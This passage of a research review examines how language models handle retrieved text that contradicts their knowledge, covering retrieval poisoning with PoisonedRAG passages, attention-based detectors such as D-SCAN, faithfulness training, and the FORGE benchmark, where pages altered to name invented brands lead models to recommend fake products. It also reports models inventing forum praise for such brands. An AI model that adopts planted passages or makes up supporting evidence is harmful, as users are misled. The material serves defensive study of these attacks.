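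| | From copying to recall | From recall to copying |
|---|---|---|
| Strength that worked best | α = 30 | α = −3 |
| Layers where it worked | Early to middle | Middle to late |
| Tokens where it worked | Only the wrong answer in the passage | The wrong answer, the subject or the last token |
| Effect on fluency | Sharp loss | Little loss |
| Highest success rate on PopQA, Gemma2-2B | 66% | 34% |
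| Highest success rate on PopQA, OLMo-2-1B | 25% | 15% |

Copying was easier to induce than recall in that it took a weaker push, worked from more places and damaged the text less. Recall was induced more often, but the success rates come from different tasks. In the recall test, the passage firmly stated a false answer to a question the model could answer from memory, while in the copying test, the wrong name appeared in a vague sentence that gave the model little reason to use it. The tenfold difference in strength is also only a rough comparison, because the vectors came from different layers and may differ in length.

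Pushing the model towards recall at the last token reduced copying but did not bring back the correct answer, which suggests that the model had already taken in the passage's claim by then. When the researchers applied the push to the wrong answer itself, Gemma's attention to that name dropped in later layers, its attention to the subject of the question rose, and the remembered answer became more probable than the wrong one. They call this effect "jamming".

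Farahani and colleagues did not test models with more than 2 billion parameters, and the effects were much weaker in the smallest one. They suggest that the mechanism may develop with scale, but two sizes are too few to tell. The prompt also told the models to copy a short answer from the context if there was one and to use memory otherwise. This instruction may account for some of the asymmetry, since it made copying the default. They used single artificial sentences as passages, without a retriever.

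Within these limits, the experiment indicates that relevance to the question triggers copying. A false sentence that answered the question led to copying, but a passing mention of the same name usually did not. Retrievers select passages for their relevance, so a poisoned passage that reaches the model often already meets this condition.

### Attention concentrates on poisoned passages

If a single poisoned passage determines an answer, the model may be giving it an unusual share of attention. Two research groups have built detectors based on this idea.

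Choudhary, Palumbo and colleagues (2026), in *Through the Stealth Lens*, a study first released in 2025, average the attention weights over all heads and layers. For each passage, they add up the attention that flows from the answer to the passage's *n* most attended tokens, where *n* is 5, 10 or all of them. They then divide by the total for all passages:

passage's share = attention to the passage / attention to all passages

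With ten harmless passages, each gets a share of roughly 10%. A poisoned passage tends to get much more, typically because it contains the false answer or phrases that strongly imply it. This raises the variance, the average squared distance of the shares from their mean. If one passage gets 28% and the other nine get 8% each, the variance is 36. The researchers' filter repeatedly removes the passage with the highest share and recalculates until the variance is 26.2 or lower, or until it has removed the assumed number of poisoned passages.

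The tests used GPT-4o and four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, with one of every ten passages poisoned. OpenAI does not reveal GPT-4o's attention weights, so the tests used Mistral-7B's instead. When a clean and a poisoned set of passages for the same question were compared, choosing the set with the higher attention variance as the poisoned one was right 78% of the time on average, against 50% for guessing. That figure covers only attacks that had succeeded, and a working system would have no clean set for comparison.

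On multiple-choice questions about the news, with passages made by the PoisonedRAG method, the filter lowered the attack's success rate from 30.0% to 8.4% for Mistral and from 25.0% to 6.8% for GPT-4o when it counted all tokens. The number of tokens counted, *n*, could greatly affect the result. For a small model derived from DeepSeek-R1, on open-ended news questions, the success rate fell from 17.0% to 8.6% with all tokens but rose to 20.3% with only five. Without any attack, the filter lowered accuracy by 4% to 6% on average, since it sometimes removes useful passages.

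The method assumes that most of the passages are harmless, that they agree on the correct answer and that at least two of them contain it. In a data void, all three assumptions may fail. In the kettle example, only the magazine test and the forum post recommend a particular kettle, so both would draw attention away from the article on limescale, and the filter might remove the honest recommendation. Choudhary and colleagues also built attacks designed to spread attention more evenly. These succeeded up to 35% of the time, but they took about a thousand times as long to run as ordinary attacks and required access to the model's internals and to the exact competing passages.

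Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Bites*, adjust for the length of each passage. Their "document attention density" is the attention that the answer pays to a passage, divided by the number of tokens in it. They turn the densities into shares *w* that add up to 1 and compute the entropy, a measure of how evenly the shares are spread:

H = −Σ w × ln(w)

If a model's attention is split equally among five passages, the entropy of the shares is ln 5, or about 1.61. If one passage gets 80% and the other four get 5% each, the entropy is 0.78. Ren and colleagues call such a drop "attention collapse". They found it in Llama-3.1-8B when they replaced two of five Wikipedia passages with PoisonedRAG texts.

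D-SCAN is a simple classifier trained on this and other attention measures. Given one poisoned and one clean case, it scored the poisoned one higher 93%, 83% and 91% of the time on three sets of questions that require combining several facts. (This measure, the AUC, is 50% for random guessing.) Those results use ten answers per question. With a single answer, as in ordinary use, the figures were 87%, 80% and 88%.

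The poisoned answers also looked more certain than the clean ones, with higher token probabilities and less variation across repeated answers to the same question. A detector that treats uncertainty as a sign of error would therefore miss them, and asking the model several times would mostly produce the same false answer.

D-SCAN's results come from one model and one method of attack, so the classifier may have learned to recognise PoisonedRAG texts rather than false claims in general. Dividing by length also gives a high density to any short passage containing one name that the model attends to heavily, whether or not the passage is true. Half of the test cases were poisoned, but in a real service, perhaps one answer in a thousand draws on a poisoned passage, so even a low rate of false alarms would produce many more false alarms than correct ones.

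### Does attention show what caused the answer?

A high attention weight shows that a head read from a token, but not how that affected the output. The token's value vector may be small, or a later layer may cancel its effect. Some attention also has little to do with content. Wu and colleagues found that when a model failed to find the needle and made up an answer, its retrieval heads mostly attended to the first token of the input, which often receives high attention. Choudhary and colleagues average over all heads, which mixes the few that copy text with the many that don't.

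Ren and colleagues found that D-SCAN detected poisoned passages even when the model answered correctly, so concentrated attention is not enough to make a model adopt a claim. Detection was better when the attack succeeded, which is consistent with attention contributing to the attack's success. But the evidence does not establish their conclusion that attacks succeed by "hijacking" attention, because they observed the attention without changing it. Choudhary and colleagues more cautiously describe attention as a proxy for influence, not a causal measure.

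Interventions provide better evidence of cause. Masking retrieval heads makes models lose information from the text, and Farahani and colleagues' vector changes which answer a model gives. But a head may have contributed even if masking it has no effect, because other heads can take over, as Lin and colleagues saw. The simplest way to test whether a passage caused an answer is still to run the model without that passage and compare the answers, which requires no access to the model's internals.

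### Training a model to follow the supplied text

Language models learn to copy from context during ordinary training on text. Developers can strengthen this tendency afterwards, since RAG helps only if the model follows the retrieved passages. Researchers call this behaviour faithfulness to the context, which *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (2026) distinguishes from being correct about the world.

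One way to train a model to prefer the context over its own knowledge is to make passages false on purpose. *Faithfulness-QA* (Ju, Wang and Zhang, 2026) does this by taking passages from two standard question sets and replacing the names that answer the questions with other names of the same type. This produced 99,094 training examples. If a model answered from memory, its answer would usually be true but would count as wrong in training.

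*Context-DPO* (2024) applies the same idea to pairs of responses. The training raises the probability of a preferred response relative to a rejected one, and the preferred response is the one that follows a deliberately false passage. In both cases, training increases

p(the passage's answer | question, passage)

for passages that contradict what the model knows. Somebody who plants a poisoned passage wants exactly this probability to be high. The model has no direct way to tell from the contradiction whether a passage is an update, a training example or a lie.

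Some training also teaches models when to ignore a passage, usually based on its relevance. For *CUB* (2025), a comparison of techniques for improving the use of context, researchers trained models to follow relevant passages, including false ones, and to rely on memory when the passage was irrelevant. A poisoned passage about the right topic would count as relevant, so this training would teach the model to follow it. In *Improving Contextual Faithfulness of Large Language Models via Retrieval Heads-Induced Optimization* (2025), simply fine-tuning Llama 2 models to use the supplied text made their long answers more faithful to it than two earlier methods did. Both are research projects on open models, so they don't show how much of this training commercial assistants receive.

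In *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization*, Sun, Chow and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B only to resist misleading context. It improved slightly at that but became much worse at using correct context. They also tested models on 1,000 questions with no added context and with misleading, correct or irrelevant context. Misleading context lowered the accuracy of GPT-5.5 from 96.0% to 86.1% and that of Gemini 3.1 Pro from 96.9% to 84.5%.

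Mixing all four conditions equally worked better. Among questions that Qwen3-4B could answer without help, the share it got wrong when given misleading context fell from 35.0% to 16.3%, and accuracy in the other conditions did not drop. However, the training data included the correct answers, so the model could learn from examples where following the context was a mistake. *When Context Misleads* (2026) reports a similar trade-off with a method that adjusts the model's token probabilities as it writes. A stronger correction towards memory produced more true answers when passages were false, but it also made the model depart from correct passages more often.

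## When does a passage override what the model already knows?

A knowledge conflict occurs when a passage contradicts the model's parametric knowledge or another passage. When only one passage is relevant to the question, recent models usually repeat its answer, even if they would have answered correctly without the passage. How often they do so depends on how well known the fact is, how plausible the false answer looks, and how researchers design the test.

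### Swapping the answer

The standard experiment starts with a question that the model answers correctly and a passage that supports the answer. The researchers replace the answer in the passage with a false one, ask again and see which answer the model gives. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues automated the swap in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (2021). In a passage stating that the United States declared war on Germany in 1917, they replaced "Germany" with "Taiwan", and the model still answered "Germany".

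They summarised the results as a memorization ratio:

M = remembered answers / (remembered answers + answers from the passage)

If a model given 100 altered passages gives the remembered answer 20 times, the passage's answer 50 times and some other answer 30 times, M is 20/70, or about 29%. The ratio ignores the 30 other answers, so a low value doesn't mean that the model usually gives the passage's answer.

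Longpre and colleagues trained versions of T5, an older Google model, to answer questions from a passage, then tested them. When the training questions were real Google searches, T5 rarely gave the passage's answer more than half the time and gave the remembered answer up to 20% of the time. When the training questions were about news articles, it gave the remembered answer up to 75% of the time. Larger versions relied on memory more. On questions from the training set, among cases where T5 gave either the passage's answer or the remembered one, the share of remembered answers rose from under 15% for the smallest model (60 million parameters) to at least 50% for the largest (11 billion).

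The researchers treated this as a fault, because a model that ignores its passages cannot keep up with changing facts. To fix it, they added altered passages to the training data. M fell from 27.1% to 1.9% on test questions whose answers had appeared in training. Accuracy with unaltered passages also rose, from 32.9% to 40.0%, on questions whose answers were new to the model. Training on several passages per question had a similar effect on M. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (Chen, Zhang and Choi, 2022) reported a ratio below 3.6% on the Google questions for a model trained this way.

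A model's memory is most reliable for facts that appear often in its training text. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen, Asai and colleagues, 2022) introduced PopQA, a set of questions that uses monthly Wikipedia page views to measure how well known each subject is. Retrieved passages helped most with little-known subjects. A system that considered a subject's popularity when combining memory with retrieval did up to 10% better still, which suggests that passages sometimes led the model to answer wrongly when it already knew the right answer.

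### Coherent false passages

Swapping a name in a passage can leave traces of the original answer. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, give the example of a sentence that calls London the capital of the USA but still mentions the Washington Monument. They suspected that earlier models had ignored such passages because the text was incoherent, so they had ChatGPT write new passages supporting the contrary answer.

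Eight models then chose between the remembered answer, the contrary answer and "uncertain". When they were given only two passages, both contradicting the remembered answer, the memorization ratio on PopQA was between 1.7% and 15.8%, and GPT-4's was 8.9%. The same models had mostly given the remembered answer when the passages contained swapped names. Much of the apparent resistance to contrary passages in earlier experiments may therefore have come from the clumsiness of the passages.

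When one passage supported the remembered answer and one contradicted it, GPT-4's ratio rose to 65.4%, and it was about 80% for the most popular subjects. Xie and colleagues call this confirmation bias, but ChatGPT (43.0%) and the open model Vicuna-7B (45.9%) were below the 50% that an even split would give. There is clearer evidence that a single supporting passage brought back many of the remembered answers. The model itself had written that passage from memory, which may have made its effect unusually strong.

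These ratios do not measure accuracy, because the researchers kept questions that a model had answered wrongly from memory. For those questions, the contrary passage could be the true one. ChatGPT had been wrong about as often as right on PopQA.

### Confidence and plausibility

In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) varied how wrong the passage was. They collected 1,294 questions about drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places, each with a document containing the answer. They then multiplied numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10, moved years by up to a century, and replaced names with variants that ranged from slight to comical. They also counted cases where the document was right and the model's memory was wrong. Without those, a model could get a perfect score by ignoring every document.

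| Model | Followed a false document when memory was right | Followed a true document when memory was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 90.1% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1% | 88.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0% | 86.0% |
| Llama 3 | 52.9% | 79.3% |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 90.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 84.1% |

Newer versions have replaced all of these models, but comparing them still shows that a model can become better at rejecting false corrections without rejecting more true ones. Claude Opus adopted only about half as many false corrections as GPT-4o, although the two accepted true ones equally often.

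All the models adopted false values less often as those values moved further from their own answers. The researchers could measure confidence only in the three models that reveal token probabilities, by averaging the probabilities of the tokens in the answer each model gave without a document. For every ten-point rise in this confidence, the model became 1 to 4.5 points less likely to follow the document, depending on the subject. Even at the steepest rate, going from no confidence to complete confidence would lower adoption by only 45 points, so high confidence gives only limited protection.

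### Newer models

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested five more recent models on 450 PopQA questions. In the basic test, a single sentence stating a false answer came before the question. In another test, the model first answered from memory, then received the same sentence in the next turn, presented as a new source that contradicted its answer. The table shows how often each model gave the false answer.

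| Model | Sentence before the question | After answering, little-known subjects | After answering, well-known subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 95.3% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 94.6% | 71.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 94.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 64.4% | 43.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 84.6% | 53.8% |

The basic test is closer to ordinary RAG, in which the model reads the passages before it answers. In that test, popularity made almost no difference to any model except Llama. It clearly affected the other models only when their own answers were part of the conversation, and even then it hardly affected Gemini.

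Some of these false answers did not replace correct ones, since the models had answered between 38% and 60% of the questions wrongly with no passage. A third version of the test, which separates out those cases, reminded the model of its earlier answer and gave the false sentence in the same message. Among questions that the model had answered correctly, GPT-5.5 switched to the false answer 98.2% of the time, Gemini 96.2%, Claude 93.2%, DeepSeek 77.5% and Llama 56.6%. The correct answers were still available to the models, however. When the prompt told them to use their own knowledge because the document might contain errors, GPT-5.5 gave the false answer only 6.1% of the time and Claude 7.6%, though DeepSeek still did so 70.8% of the time.

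Most of the questions concerned films, books and other creative works. The scoring looked for names in the answer, so it may have miscounted answers that mentioned both. GPT-5.5 did far better in the tests by Sun, Chow and colleagues described earlier, where misleading context lowered its accuracy by only ten points. It may have known those facts better, since it answered 96% of those questions correctly unaided, compared with 62% on PopQA. But that can't be the whole explanation, because it readily gave up correct answers on PopQA, so the form of the misleading text probably matters too.

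In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) first identified answers that a model gave consistently when they reworded the question. They then showed the model a passage that agreed with its answer, contradicted it plausibly, or contradicted it absurdly. For example, if a model attributes the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos to a boulder, a plausible contradiction would attribute them to Mars's gravity, and an absurd one to a dance party.

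When told to answer from its own knowledge, GPT-5.2 gave its original answer 89.2% of the time with the agreeing passage, 71.8% with the absurd one and 33.7% with the plausible one. Some of the answers it changed after a plausible contradiction may still have been correct, because those contradictions came from collections of questions with more than one acceptable answer. When told to rely only on the passage, GPT-5.2 was about 31 points less accurate with absurd passages than with agreeing ones, so what a model already knows can also interfere with how it reads a passage.

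### Do artificial conflicts predict behaviour on real pages?

Most of these passages came from a program or a language model. Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues (2024), in *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, compared two such artificial collections, CounterFact and ConflictQA, with text from the web. They used search engines to find evidence for and against 1,329 claims that professional fact-checkers had examined. Human annotators then judged whether each of the 5,490 passages supported or refuted its claim. Half of the passages took no clear position or lacked enough information to settle the claim, and the artificial collections leave out such passages.

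Direct conflicts with memory were also less common in the web collection. Supporting passages there contradicted the verdict that Llama 3.1 8B gave from memory in 58% of cases, compared with 97% in CounterFact. Refuting passages in ConflictQA contradicted it in 71% of cases.

To measure how far a passage moved the model, the researchers compared the probability P of each possible verdict ("true", "false" or "none") with and without the passage:

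change = (P with passage − P without) / (1 − P without)

This formula applies when the probability rises. For example, if the probability of "true" goes from 60% to 80%, the change is 0.5, because the passage has produced half of the largest possible increase. When the probability falls, the denominator is P without the passage. The final score averages the three changes, counting each as positive if it goes in the direction of the evidence.

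In the artificial collections, passages that refuted a claim often made the models less likely to reject it. This rarely happened with web text. Supporting passages had a weaker effect in the web collection than in the artificial ones. In ConflictQA, the models made more use of supporting passages that shared many words with the claim, but in the web collection this overlap did little to predict how much they used a passage.

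Hagström and colleagues tested only two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia 6.9B, and only on checking claims. Their results are still a reason not to treat a 98% adoption rate in the laboratory as an estimate for ordinary web searches. That rate may be a better guide to poisoned passages, because an attacker can make them clear, direct and relevant to the question, much like the passages in artificial tests.

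In *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence*, Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues (2025) gave models health questions, each with one document. Some documents were real web pages that human assessors had judged helpful or harmful, and others were adversarial documents that a language model had written to mislead. The table shows how often GPT-5 reached the correct conclusion on neutrally worded questions.

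| Document supplied | General health (27 questions) | COVID-19 treatments (22 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.6% | 86.3% |
| Helpful web page | 98.7% | 94.8% |
| Harmful web page | 43.4% | 80.2% |
| Most damaging type of adversarial document | 2.6% | 31.1% |

A real harmful page therefore cut GPT-5's accuracy on general health questions by almost half. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Haiku and three open models showed the same pattern. Because there were so few questions, the accuracy figures without a document are uncertain by about 15 points either way. The drop on general health questions is much larger than that, but the drop from 86.3% to 80.2% on COVID-19 questions could be due to chance.

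GPT-5 answered both sets of questions about equally well without a document, but misleading text harmed its answers much less on the COVID-19 questions. Its accuracy without a document evidently didn't show how easily misleading text would change its answers. Amirshahi and colleagues suggest that developers trained models more carefully on COVID-19 because so much misinformation circulated about it. The documents for the two sets also came from different collections, which could account for part of the difference.

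Adding a helpful document next to a misleading one restored some correct answers, as it had in the experiment by Xie and colleagues. On general health questions worded in favour of the truth, GPT-4.1 was right 1.7% of the time with only the most damaging type of document, and 39% to 45% with a helpful document added. Even without documents, its accuracy on general health questions fell from 88.9% to 66.7% when the question presupposed the wrong answer.

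### Updating or resisting

In September 2022, Kazakhstan changed the name of its capital from Nur-Sultan back to Astana. A model trained on text from before that month would answer "Nur-Sultan" and would need a passage to correct it. Suppose that a forum post also falsely reports that Mongolia renamed Ulaanbaatar last autumn. Both reports are plausible and contradict an answer the model could give with confidence, and nothing in the text itself shows which one is false. The model would therefore get one of the two cases wrong if it always trusted the passage or always trusted its memory.

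Wu, Wu and Zou recorded GPT-4o both accepting and rejecting a document's answer to the same question. Asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation in adults with psychiatric disorders, it answered 20 mg from memory, while the reference answer was 30 mg. With the true document, it changed its answer to 30 mg. With a document altered to state 45 mg, it answered 45 mg. When the document stated 300 mg, it went back to 20 mg. It rejected 300 mg because that dose was implausible, but its readiness to accept a correction led it to the dangerous 45 mg as well as the correct 30 mg.

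Models also tend to resist passages about facts that change over time, which are the facts for which people most need retrieval. In experiments reviewed in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), the most consistent sign that a passage would fail to change the answer was that the fact changes over time or is disputed, ahead of the subject's popularity. Jeripity Venkata looked for a similar pattern in PopQA, using the number of edits to each subject's Wikidata entry, and found none. PopQA consists mostly of stable facts, so both results may be right.

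One argument for having models defer to the passage is how little they know without one. GPT-4o answered 8.8% of ClashEval's news questions correctly from memory and 97.1% with the right document. A company that connects a model to its own files also wants answers from those files, even if the model learned something different elsewhere.

Arithmetic also supports them. Suppose the model's memory is right on 90% of questions, the passage is right on 97%, and their errors are independent. Out of 1,000 questions, only the passage will be right on 97 (0.97 × 0.10 × 1,000) and only memory will be right on 27 (0.90 × 0.03 × 1,000). Always following the passage therefore gives 70 more correct answers than always following memory.

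But this calculation assumes that false passages turn up at random. An attacker chooses which question to target, and the passage retrieved for that question may be false every time, however reliable the collection is on average. For example, a system with a 97% success rate may still fail people who ask about the one drug whose page an attacker has altered.

The argument for resisting a retrieved passage is that the model can check it against memory, which nobody can change by editing a web page today. This check is most useful for facts that rarely change, such as the boiling point of water. On general health questions, GPT-5 would have done far better if it had ignored the harmful pages. The results for Claude Opus also show that a model can reject more false documents while still accepting true ones.

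However, a model can't use memory to check claims about things it has never encountered, which is why knowledge of real brands protects only some product recommendations. Memory can also be wrong, and a model that resists documents more strongly is then more likely to keep its error. Wu, Wu and Zou tried a correction that converts the model's confidence in each answer, with and without the document, to a percentile and keeps the answer with the higher one. GPT-4o's overall accuracy rose from 61.5% to 75.4%, and it adopted about two-thirds fewer false values, but it also kept a wrong answer from memory four times as often. The test deliberately contains many false documents, and the same correction could lower accuracy in a service where nearly all the documents are true.

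A model can tell the user that its sources conflict instead of silently choosing one. Sun, Bai and Dredze tested this by supplying one passage that agreed with the model's own answer and one that contradicted it. To get full marks, the model had to present both answers. GPT-5.2 scored 66.6 out of 100 when the contradiction was absurd and 59.7 when it was plausible, so it did worse when a user would most need to know about the conflict.

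## Why do models recommend products that exist only in planted text?

A model has no prior information about an invented brand such as Quellmar that could contradict a forum post praising it. Luo and Chen built the FORGE benchmark to measure how often models recommend such brands.

### Swapping one name

FORGE uses the 225 Chinese product requests described earlier, 15 in each of 15 categories. They cover products and services such as routers, running shoes and bakeries in Shenzhen, and each asks for five recommendations. For each request, Luo and Chen gave all the models the same ten saved pages.

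They then identified the most prominent brand on each page. Software proposed candidates and a reviewer made the final choice. A second reviewer rechecked 300 pages and picked the same brand for 75% of them. In the main test, the researchers took the first three pages and replaced each page's main brand with the same invented one. They kept each page's address, position and remaining text unchanged.

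The table shows how often each model's answer included the invented brand, and how often the brand came first in the list.

| Model | Recommended the fake | Ranked it first |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 13.3% | 5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.9% | 11% |
| o4-mini | 28.4% | 16% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 31.1% | 16% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 36.9% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.4% | 21% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 45.8% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.6% | 32% |
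| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.8% | 30% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.6% | 25% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 73.3% | 45% |
| Ministral-3R | 73.8% | 53% |
| Average | 42.7% | 24% |

Larger models did not reliably recommend fewer fake products. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended them three times as often as the smaller Gemini 3 Flash, and Qwen3.6-27B, a mid-sized open model, did so less often than either Claude model. Each rate has a margin of error of roughly 4 to 7 percentage points, so small gaps between models mean little. OpenAI has since released several successors to GPT-5.4.

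The invented names almost never appeared without the altered pages, and nearly all of them were in the list of recommendations. Of the five chance matches, four occurred because the two characters of an invented name were also part of a common Chinese phrase, and the fifth was the nickname of a real line of backpacks.

Luo and Chen searched the text around each product name for 36 phrases that might signal a warning, such as "avoid" and "do not recommend". Ten of 1,154 answers contained one. They read the eight clearest cases and found no warnings against the product; one answer praised a bicycle light for its "warning function". For models that reason before answering, Luo and Chen counted only the final answer, so a model that considered the fake product but then dropped it would not count as fooled.

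The rates didn't depend much on the exact prompt or sampling method. The researchers retested two open models on 75 products with reworded requests, different standing instructions and random sampling, and no change moved the rate by more than 8 percentage points.

The single polluted page in the paper's title comes from a smaller experiment with only the six open models and 45 digital products. With one altered page in first place, GLM-4.6V-Flash and Ministral-3R recommended the fake 27% of the time, Qwen3.6-27B 11% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 9%. The other two Qwen models did so for one product out of 45. A single altered page further down the list had little effect, with rates of 1% to 4% averaged over the models. These rates might be higher for restaurants, since digital products were the hardest kind to fake.

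### Phones and restaurants

Averaged over the twelve models, the invented brand appeared in 22.8% of answers about phones and PCs and in 81.7% of answers about places to eat. The rates for home appliances (30.0%) and electronic accessories (30.6%) were close to the rate for phones and PCs. Personal services (60.6%), food supplements (60.0%) and skincare (56.7%) had some of the highest rates.

A model's overall rate can hide differences between product categories. Gemini 3 Flash never recommended an invented home appliance or makeup brand, but it recommended an invented business in 60% of its answers about personal services. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended an invented place to eat in all 15 of its answers about dining.

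Luo and Chen repeated the test in English on three categories, with ten new products in each and pages from a US search.

| Category | Chinese | English |
|---|---|---|
| Phones and similar devices | 23% | 43% |
| Skincare | 57% | 58% |
| Restaurants (Shenzhen, San Francisco) | 82% | 87% |

The categories ranked in the same order in English as in Chinese, but the models ranked differently. Gemini 3 Flash, the most resistant model in Chinese, went from 7% to 70% on both phones and skincare. Eight of the twelve models had English averages within ten points of their Chinese averages, which Luo and Chen take as a sign that the results generalise. But some of those averages hide large shifts in opposite directions. Claude Opus 4.7 rose 40 points on phones and fell 43 on skincare, but its average changed by only five. The English figures for individual models are rough, because each category has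 ten products and each product counts for ten points.

### No right answer to contradict

A request for the five best restaurants in Shenzhen has no single correct answer, unlike a question about the boiling point of water at sea level. Even without planted text, recommendations vary a great deal. The marketing company BrightEdge found that AI tools gave conflicting brand recommendations for 61.9% of shopping queries, according to Storyboard18's *Online shoppers face confusion as ChatGPT and Google AI differ* (2025). ConsumerAffairs (2026) reported a test by the marketing agency Fractl in which about half of the suggested brands changed when someone asked the same question twice. An unfamiliar name in such a list does not conflict with anything the model learned in training, and a user who compares two answers would expect different names anyway.

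Some markets do have well-known leaders. To find out where models agree on them, Luo and Chen asked the six open models for recommendations without giving them any pages. They compared each pair of answers with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of brands that appear in both answers by the number that appear in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If two models each name five kettle brands and have three in common, they name seven brands in total, and J is 3/7, or about 0.43. The researchers averaged J over all pairs of models and all products in a category.

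Models recommended fewer fake products in categories where they agreed more about real brands. Across the 15 categories, the correlation was r = −0.65, where −1 would be a perfect downward line and 0 no linear relationship. Agreement therefore accounts for about 42% (r²) of the variation between categories. Luo and Chen conclude that models resist recommending fakes where they have reliable information about the real brands.

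But agreement measures knowledge only indirectly. Models tend to agree when a few companies dominate a market, and the pages retrieved for such a market also keep mentioning the same few companies. Before the researchers altered them, the ten pages for a request about phones or PCs had an average of 6.8 different leading brands. The average for dining was 9.1, so hardly any real restaurant led more than one page, but the fake one led three. The fake restaurant might therefore have won because the pages supported it unusually strongly, even if the model knew Shenzhen's restaurants well.

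The researchers' more detailed analysis fits this explanation at least as well. In four open models, the number of different real brands in a category's pages predicted adoption somewhat better than how closely a model's own suggestions matched those of other models. Scattered evidence and thin knowledge usually occur together in real markets, so FORGE can't fully separate their effects.

Another comparison suggests that models recommend a fake product less often when real competitors appear alongside it. For 75 of the products, Luo and Chen added a paragraph about the fake to pages and left the rest, including the real brands, unchanged. The average adoption rate was 25%, compared with 38% for swapping the name and 78% for replacing the whole page with an invented review. The added paragraph also mentioned the fake less often than the other versions did, which could explain part of the gap.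 However, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 recommended the fake more often after the added paragraph than after the name swap.

The resulting answers look normal. A model that obeys an embedded instruction may do something the user never asked for, which a monitoring system could detect. In FORGE, however, the altered pages contain no instructions, and a user who asks for five products gets five with reasons; the only error is that one of them doesn't exist.

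### Does reasoning help?

Many recent models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, which might help them spot a fake product. Luo and Chen tested two open models on the same 225 requests with reasoning switched on and with it switched off.

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 38.7% | 56.9% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 71.6% | 80.4% |

Reasoning made both models recommend the fake more often. Qwen recommended the fake only with reasoning on for 53 products, and only with reasoning off for 12.

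The researchers also sorted 1,350 answers from the main test of the six open models by what happened to the fake product, and measured the length of the reasoning.

| What the model did | Answers | Median length of reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Never mentioned the fake | 340 | 1,312 characters |
| Mentioned it but did not recommend it | 307 | 7,983 characters |
| Recommended it | 703 | 1,360 characters |

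When a model noticed the fake and left it out, its reasoning was about six times as long as when it recommended the fake. This is compatible with the harm that reasoning did in the other test. Reasoning may lead a model to go through the pages and pick out the brands they praise, including the fake, but the model may only occasionally reason long enough to find grounds for rejecting it. Luo and Chen interpret their results in much this way.

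Suppose, as a made-up example, that reasoning makes a model seriously consider the fake product in 30 more of every 100 requests, and that prolonged scrutiny leads it to reject the product in 12 of those 30. Adoption would still rise by 18 percentage points, and the 12 rejections would have the longest reasoning.

Making a model reason for longer may not protect it. A long chain of reasoning is more likely to mention every brand on the pages, so answers that mention the fake one will tend to be longer. The six models also differ in how much they usually write. In the on-and-off test, Qwen3.5-9B averaged about 2,600 tokens of reasoning and GLM-4.6V-Flash about 500. If the models that write most are also the most resistant, pooling their answers would produce a gap even if length made no difference within any one model.

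The researchers capped each output at 8,192 tokens, which might also have affected the results. They don't explain how they counted outputs that reached the cap while the model was still reasoning. Those outputs would contain no recommendation and could have been counted as resistance.

Comparing the same requests with reasoning on and off avoids these problems, but the size of the effect is uncertain. In the main test, Qwen3.5-9B recommended the fake product in 45.8% of answers and GLM-4.6V-Flash in 73.3%. The table gives much higher rates for the same models with reasoning on, although the products and stated settings were the same. Luo and Chen do not explain the discrepancy. If the main test's rates replaced the table's reasoning-on rates, reasoning would increase recommendations of the fake product by about 7 percentage points in Qwen and 2 in GLM, instead of 18 and 9.

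### Invented praise

Models that recommended a fake product often made up evidence in its favour. For a request about screen protectors, the altered pages contained an invented brand, Langyu. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked it second and wrote that technology forums often recommended it and that it had survived repeated drop tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro ranked it first and called it a frequent first choice in reviews and user forums. Luo and Chen found none of these claims on the three pages that named Langyu.

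Social proof is a claim that other people use or approve of a product. The researchers listed 14 phrases typical of it and found them 1.5 to 11 times as often in answers that recommended the fake product as in answers that didn't. The answers that recommended it also contained fewer expressions of doubt.

Part of that difference may come from the kind of request. Answers about restaurants contain the most fakes, and they probably also mention reputation more often, because people choose restaurants largely by reputation. Comparing the fake and real brands within the same answer would be more informative. In the Langyu case, DeepSeek also described UGREEN, a real manufacturer, as a favourite of user communities, so models may write this way about anything they recommend.

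The effect on a buyer is the same in either case. Someone who reads that several forums recommend Langyu will think that many people have tried it, but the model's only evidence is three altered pages. If these answers are posted on a website, a retriever might later supply them as further evidence for the brand.

### Could a careful reader have known better?

A careful person who had to name five screen protectors from the same ten pages, without looking anything up, might well include Langyu. It is the leading brand on three of the pages, where everything written about genuine products now describes it instead, and no page contains any doubt about whether the company exists. About half of the real brands that the models recommended appeared on fewer than three pages, so by this measure Langyu has better support than many genuine choices.

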